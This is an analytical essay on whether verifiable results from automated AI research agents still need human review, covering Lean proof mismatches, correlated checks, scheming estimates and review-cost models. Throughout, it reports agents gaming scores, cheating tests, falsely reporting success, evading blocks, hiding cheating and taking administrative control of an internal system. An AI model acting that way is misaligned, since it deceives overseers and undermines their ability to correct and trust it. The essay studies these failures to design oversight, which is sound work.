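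Reviewers also need to know the subject. Li and colleagues cite a case in which METR examined agents competing to train a small language model quickly. Some agents froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as they reached the target. METR needed the person who runs the competition to separate these fragile gains from legitimate ones.

Human experts often disagree as well. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line. A single human approval is therefore fairly weak evidence that a paper is sound.

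A good score can make reviewers less careful. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people trust automation too much when it appears competent, and abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Someone who knows a method scored 0.97 may look for reasons it works instead of asking whether it does. Reviewers could guard against this by assessing the method before seeing its score. The August study would allow this because its agents described each method in a paper without results.

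### Methods that people may not understand

Wen and colleagues use the term "alien science" for ideas that people would not have thought of. So far, they have been able to understand what their agents came up with. Their example of an alien idea is a method called Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels fit best with the strong model's internal picture of the data. To choose them, it combines four measurements:

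- whether the label can be predicted from the model's internal representation of the example
- whether similar examples have the same label
- how many similar examples there are
- whether the weak teacher was moderately uncertain, instead of very sure or guessing

A person can follow each step of the agents' methods, even if the combination is unexpected. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Agents could then find methods that work for reasons nobody can explain. People could still measure how well such a method performs on the available tests, but they would struggle to predict where it would fail.

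The evidence is mixed on whether methods are becoming harder to follow. In the April study, complexity rose early on and then levelled off while scores kept rising. In the August study, complexity rose throughout the search on all ten alignment failures. But Chen and colleagues found that the link between complexity and high scores weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a run. Asking agents for simpler methods might therefore reduce performance only slightly.

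Wen and colleagues propose legibility training, which would reward agents both for good results and for work that people can understand, but they haven't tested it. Li and colleagues have tried something related, training models to respond to clarifications and corrections from simulated users. This raised the share of programming problems that a small model solved over several turns of conversation from 23.0% to 43.2%. The model also solved more tasks on a separate software test, but the simulated users had to correct it more than before. Following a conversation is also a different skill from explaining an unfamiliar method.

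It is hard to decide what legibility training should reward. If people or models only rate how clear an explanation is, an agent could learn to write convincing explanations that leave out how the method works. A stricter test would be whether someone else can rebuild the method from the explanation and get a similar score. Bertran and colleagues ran this test with fresh agents and very short descriptions. But an agent can follow instructions without knowing why they work, so a better test of understanding would be to ask a person who has read the explanation to predict which new datasets the method will fail on.

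## The argument that verifiable tasks still need human review

After its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic concluded that any use of automated researchers will require evaluations that the agents can't tamper with, and will require people to inspect both the results and the methods. It didn't explain why people have to do the inspecting or how much they have to inspect.

A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

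1. A score departs from the goal it stands for in ways that its designers can't fully list in advance.
2. A capable search for high scores finds some of these departures.
3. Automated checks are stand-ins for the goal too, so they can miss the same departures.
4. People can still recognise many of the departures at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, people should review a result before anyone relies on it. The argument requires only that reviewers catch enough of the false results that automated checks miss to justify the effort. It doesn't depend on agents intending to cheat, or on people being better judges than machines in general.

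### A sound checker and the wrong theorem

Mathematics offers the best example of a score that seems to match its goal. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Ding and colleagues argue that automated discovery is trustworthy when a verifier like this, rather than the model's own judgement, determines which results count. Nobody has to list the ways a proof might go wrong, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

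But the kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, but the false statement still compiles because it is valid code.

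That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement true but trivial is worse. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose someone wants a proof that a is at least as large as b and writes this as a − b ≥ 0. The formal statement is true for any two natural numbers, so the kernel will accept a short proof that reveals nothing about a and b. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists this kind of subtraction among the common causes of mistranslation, along with missing brackets and forgotten conditions. Sometimes the translation is faithful but the source is wrong, for example because a typo changed the problem as papers repeated it.

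*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a benchmark for automated provers, found two kinds of mistake in the benchmark's formal problems. Some were easier than the originals, and 16 had no solution as written.

An agent can also exploit the gap when it supplies part of the statement. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out that if a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, Lean checks only the proof. An agent asked to find every number with some property could answer "the set of all numbers with that property", which is trivial to prove correct but doesn't solve the problem.

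Software can catch some of these faults. For a problem with only one answer, researchers can test whether Lean would accept a second one, which would show that the statement is wrong. Language models can also compare the formal statement with the original, though not always reliably. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent couldn't prove them and kept restructuring its proofs more drastically. Only a person realised that the statements were wrong, by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every target statement before an agent tries to prove it.

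Reading a statement is often far less work than reading its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about two lines to state, while the proof that Anthropic generated is 13 million lines of code. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence for a theorem that gives an exact list, because one badly defined group would probably make the list wrong, but it would be poor evidence if a mistake in the statement could make the theorem easier to prove.

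Readers can also misunderstand what a proof covers. OpenAI included Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it released in October 2026, but in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal theorem, but it can't confirm the written argument. The researchers also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a method that works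 for every text, but it doesn't prevent people or AI systems from settling what a particular theorem means.

Formal proof therefore weakens the first premise without refuting it. Mismatches between what is checked and what is meant are mostly confined to the formal statement, where a person can look for them. According to Lean's reference manual, the value of a passed check depends on whether that statement matches its intended meaning. Most machine-learning research has no single place to look for such mismatches. Getting from a benchmark score to a claim that a model is honest takes many assumptions about the questions, the model and its future use, and nobody can write them all down for a checker.

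### Agents that rarely cheat

The premise that agents will find these departures looks weaker than it did in 2025. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model now cheats in under 1% of runs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean. But Breitner, who develops proof checkers, has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless explicitly asked to. Agents trained well enough might notice a loophole and leave it alone.

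It is unclear whether more capable models hack less. MIRI describes one study in which they hacked less and two in which they mostly hacked more, with exceptions for one developer's models in each. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that o3 increasingly favoured the grader over its human instructions as training progressed. Blocking one exploit doesn't always help. When Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

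Rates on ordinary tasks may also understate the rates on very hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own figures for coding tasks that can't be solved. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers often don't know in advance whether a problem can be solved, so a research agent could spend days on one that can't.

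Even an agent that never cheats will find some of the cases where a high score doesn't reflect the intended goal. Keeping the best of many scores rewards luck, and the fixes in Anthropic's August study made models worse at following instructions, with no sign that the agents intended this. If agents are honest, there is less reason to read every run for misconduct, but people still need to check what the winning score measures.

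### Checks that fail together

If one automated check is imperfect, a developer could add more. Suppose a developer hides three tests from the agent, and each test passes 10% of false results. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the chance that a false result passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Few human reviewers could do as well.

Now suppose that half of each test's mistakes have a common cause. For example, 5% of false results might pass every test because of a pattern that appears in the data of all three. Even if the remaining mistakes are independent, a false result now passes all three tests just over 5% of the time, about fifty times as often as before. Adding seven more tests with the same pattern would leave the figure at about 5%.

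Tests often share mistakes because the same people wrote them or took the questions from similar sources. This is how the shortcuts in Anthropic's April study survived the out-of-distribution tests. AI judges can share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated than different people's errors. Selection makes the problem worse, because a developer who tries hundreds of methods and keeps one that passes every test is also selecting for flaws that none of the tests catch.

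In July 2026, two proof checkers for Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar had published the supposed disproof, which was produced with AI assistance. One of the checkers was Lean's own kernel, and the other was a slightly outdated version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

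*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and the old version of nanoda failed to check a certain name. The false proof exploited both by putting an expression that nanoda would accept in the part the kernel didn't check. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied the kernel's approach to such definitions.

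Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This doesn't fully answer Paulson's doubt, because these were bugs found by deliberate search, not false theorems that mathematicians had come to rely on. But it suggests that a second checker helps when its code has a different origin.

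Lean's developers have since chosen checkers that should fail in different ways. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but the compiler that turns its code into a program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

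The developers could do this because they knew which parts might still fail. Benchmark designers rarely know that. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found only one system with an externally validated check inside its research loop, and it predates language models.

Even several perfect kernels would miss a badly translated theorem, because they all receive the same formal statement. A person can catch this error by comparing the statement with the original. Human reviewers are useful even if they are less accurate than the automated tests, as long as their mistakes differ from those of the tests. In the example of the three hidden tests, a reviewer who recognised only half of the false results that exploit the common pattern would cut the share of false results that pass from about 5% to 2.5%.

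### The case against a human judge

Human reviewers overlook errors, disagree with each other and can't read everything. Chen and colleagues argue for automation on safety grounds, because a benchmark decides instead of a fallible person. Their argument draws on Bowkis and colleagues' warnings about human judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, examine a more ambitious plan, in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe to use. The agents and their human colleagues would estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be confident and badly wrong even if none of the agents tried to sabotage the work.

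The argument depends on how well people can judge different tasks. Some tasks are "crisp", meaning they have clear criteria and experts agree on the answers, as with a mathematical proof. "Fuzzy" tasks lack such criteria, though people can still judge some of them well, for example whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one.

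People also make such mistakes without AI. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Physicists could correct their error later, but alignment researchers might not get the chance, since they could release a dangerous model before they discovered that their assessment was wrong.

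Agents' errors may be harder to spot than people's. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice but not the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry because agents produce so much work.

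Sound pieces of research can still lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results provide no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is still about 9%.

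All this supports Chen and colleagues only in part. A benchmark is better than human opinion for comparing hundreds of methods on the same questions, because it is faster and more consistent, and agents can't raise their scores through flattery. But someone has to decide that the benchmark measures the intended property, such as deception, and if that decision is wrong, every score is misleading. Bowkis and colleagues say that even tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. They also expect people, at this early stage, to judge whether agents have gamed a metric instead of improving the property it is meant to measure. Anthropic called for this kind of review in April.

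Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which limits the claim to failures that people had already identified and worked out how to measure.

The fourth premise requires only that people recognise many departures, and so far they have. Anthropic's researchers spotted the April hacks, and human experts identified which faults in AI agents' papers mattered most. But this premise is the most likely of the four to become false. Bowkis and colleagues expect that future alignment work may depend on arguments that people can't follow, and AI reviewers are already very good at finding some kinds of error.

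One possible response is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones. In a debate between two AI agents, for example, a person might only have to judge the step on which the agents disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain findings that depend on each other. They also suggest having an agent periodically run a few new studies that capture the main lessons of a large body of research, so that people have less to check.

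Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding agents whenever a reviewer approves a result, because the agents will learn to persuade reviewers. Agents are under less pressure to do this when reviewers read finished work and developers don't use the verdicts in training.

### Working with agents throughout a project

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for involving people much earlier. They want developers to build AI that does research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the results, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself without them. They expect this approach, which they call co-improvement, to be both faster and safer.

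Their safety argument starts from the same gap between an agent's score and the intended goal. A fully autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need, and people involved at every step have more chances to correct it. A review at the end can reject a bad result, but by then the agent may have worked for days on the wrong problem.

The claim about speed is harder to assess. Weston and Foerster point out that past breakthroughs in AI took researchers much effort and many wrong turns, so better research partners should speed up the next one. That doesn't show that people and AI together would be faster than AI alone. Human ideas made no clear difference in Anthropic's August study, where agents had a precise score to guide them. Li and colleagues, who include Weston, found that detailed human direction helped a lot in designing benchmarks, but they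 expect this to change as models improve.

Someone who has worked with the agent on a project could find the final review easier, because they know which choices were doubtful. But they may also have come to share the agent's assumptions, which an outside reviewer is more likely to question.

### Every run, every result or a sample

The argument for human review could support three policies of very different cost:

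- People review every run.
- People review every result that someone will use.
- People review the evaluation and a sample of the runs.

Anthropic's call to inspect results and methods is compatible with all three. A rough way to choose between them is to ask whether a review costs less than the harm it prevents:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that a result is false even though it passed the automated checks, d is the chance that a reviewer would recognise this, L is the loss from relying on a false result, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a reviewer spends eight hours on a result at $150 an hour, so that c is $1,200. If p is 5% and d is 50%, the review is worthwhile when a false result would cost more than

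$1,200 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $48,000

Most runs produce nothing that anyone will use, so L is close to zero and the premises don't justify reading them all. There are two exceptions. The first is runs that can do harm directly. MIRI describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to take administrative control, and OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed. The second is runs used to train a model, because training on a successful cheat makes the model more likely to cheat again, even if developers discard the result. In both cases, automated monitors should check every run and pass suspicious ones to a person.

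The premises most strongly support reviewing every result that someone will use. These are usually the top-scoring results, which are the most likely to have benefited from luck or gaming. There are also few of them. Anthropic's August study reported ten main methods from 1,601 attempts. Reviewing a random sample instead would miss most of them, since 100 runs chosen from 1,601 would have only about a 6% chance of including any particular one.

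People should review the evaluation in any case, preferably before the agents start, because a flaw in it affects every score. A formal proof needs little review beyond this. Once a person has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, others can rely on any proof of it that a sound kernel accepts, without reading the proof themselves. For low-stakes work with quick feedback, it is probably enough to review the evaluation and a sample of the runs. For example, when an agent claims to have made an internal program faster, the program's users will soon find out if it doesn't work.

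More is at stake if a developer wants to use an agent's training method on a model with millions of users, or to rely on agents' research to decide that a model is safe. Even a small chance of error could then justify an expensive review, especially if nobody would discover the error until after release. One reviewer might not be enough, and reviewers with different backgrounds would be less likely to miss the same error.

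The answer also depends on how willing the agent is to hide what it did. Suppose 2.4% of runs involve cheating, as in the August study, and reviewers read 100 runs chosen at random. If they recognise every cheat they read, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one. If agents hide their cheating so well that reviewers recognise only one case in ten, the chance falls to 21%. Finding no cheating in the sample would then be weak evidence that the agents are honest. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward than theirs could manipulate evaluations or select favourable runs.

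Reading more runs is an inefficient remedy, because concealment makes reward hacking harder to detect in each one. Reviewers need evidence from a source other than the agent. They could have people or another company's model rebuild the method from its written description and test it on data that the agent never had access to. This is practical for a training method that takes half an hour to run, but much harder for a safety assessment that combines hundreds of studies. If reviewers can't check such an assessment independently and can't follow its reasoning, their approval adds very little, and the developer shouldn't rely on it.
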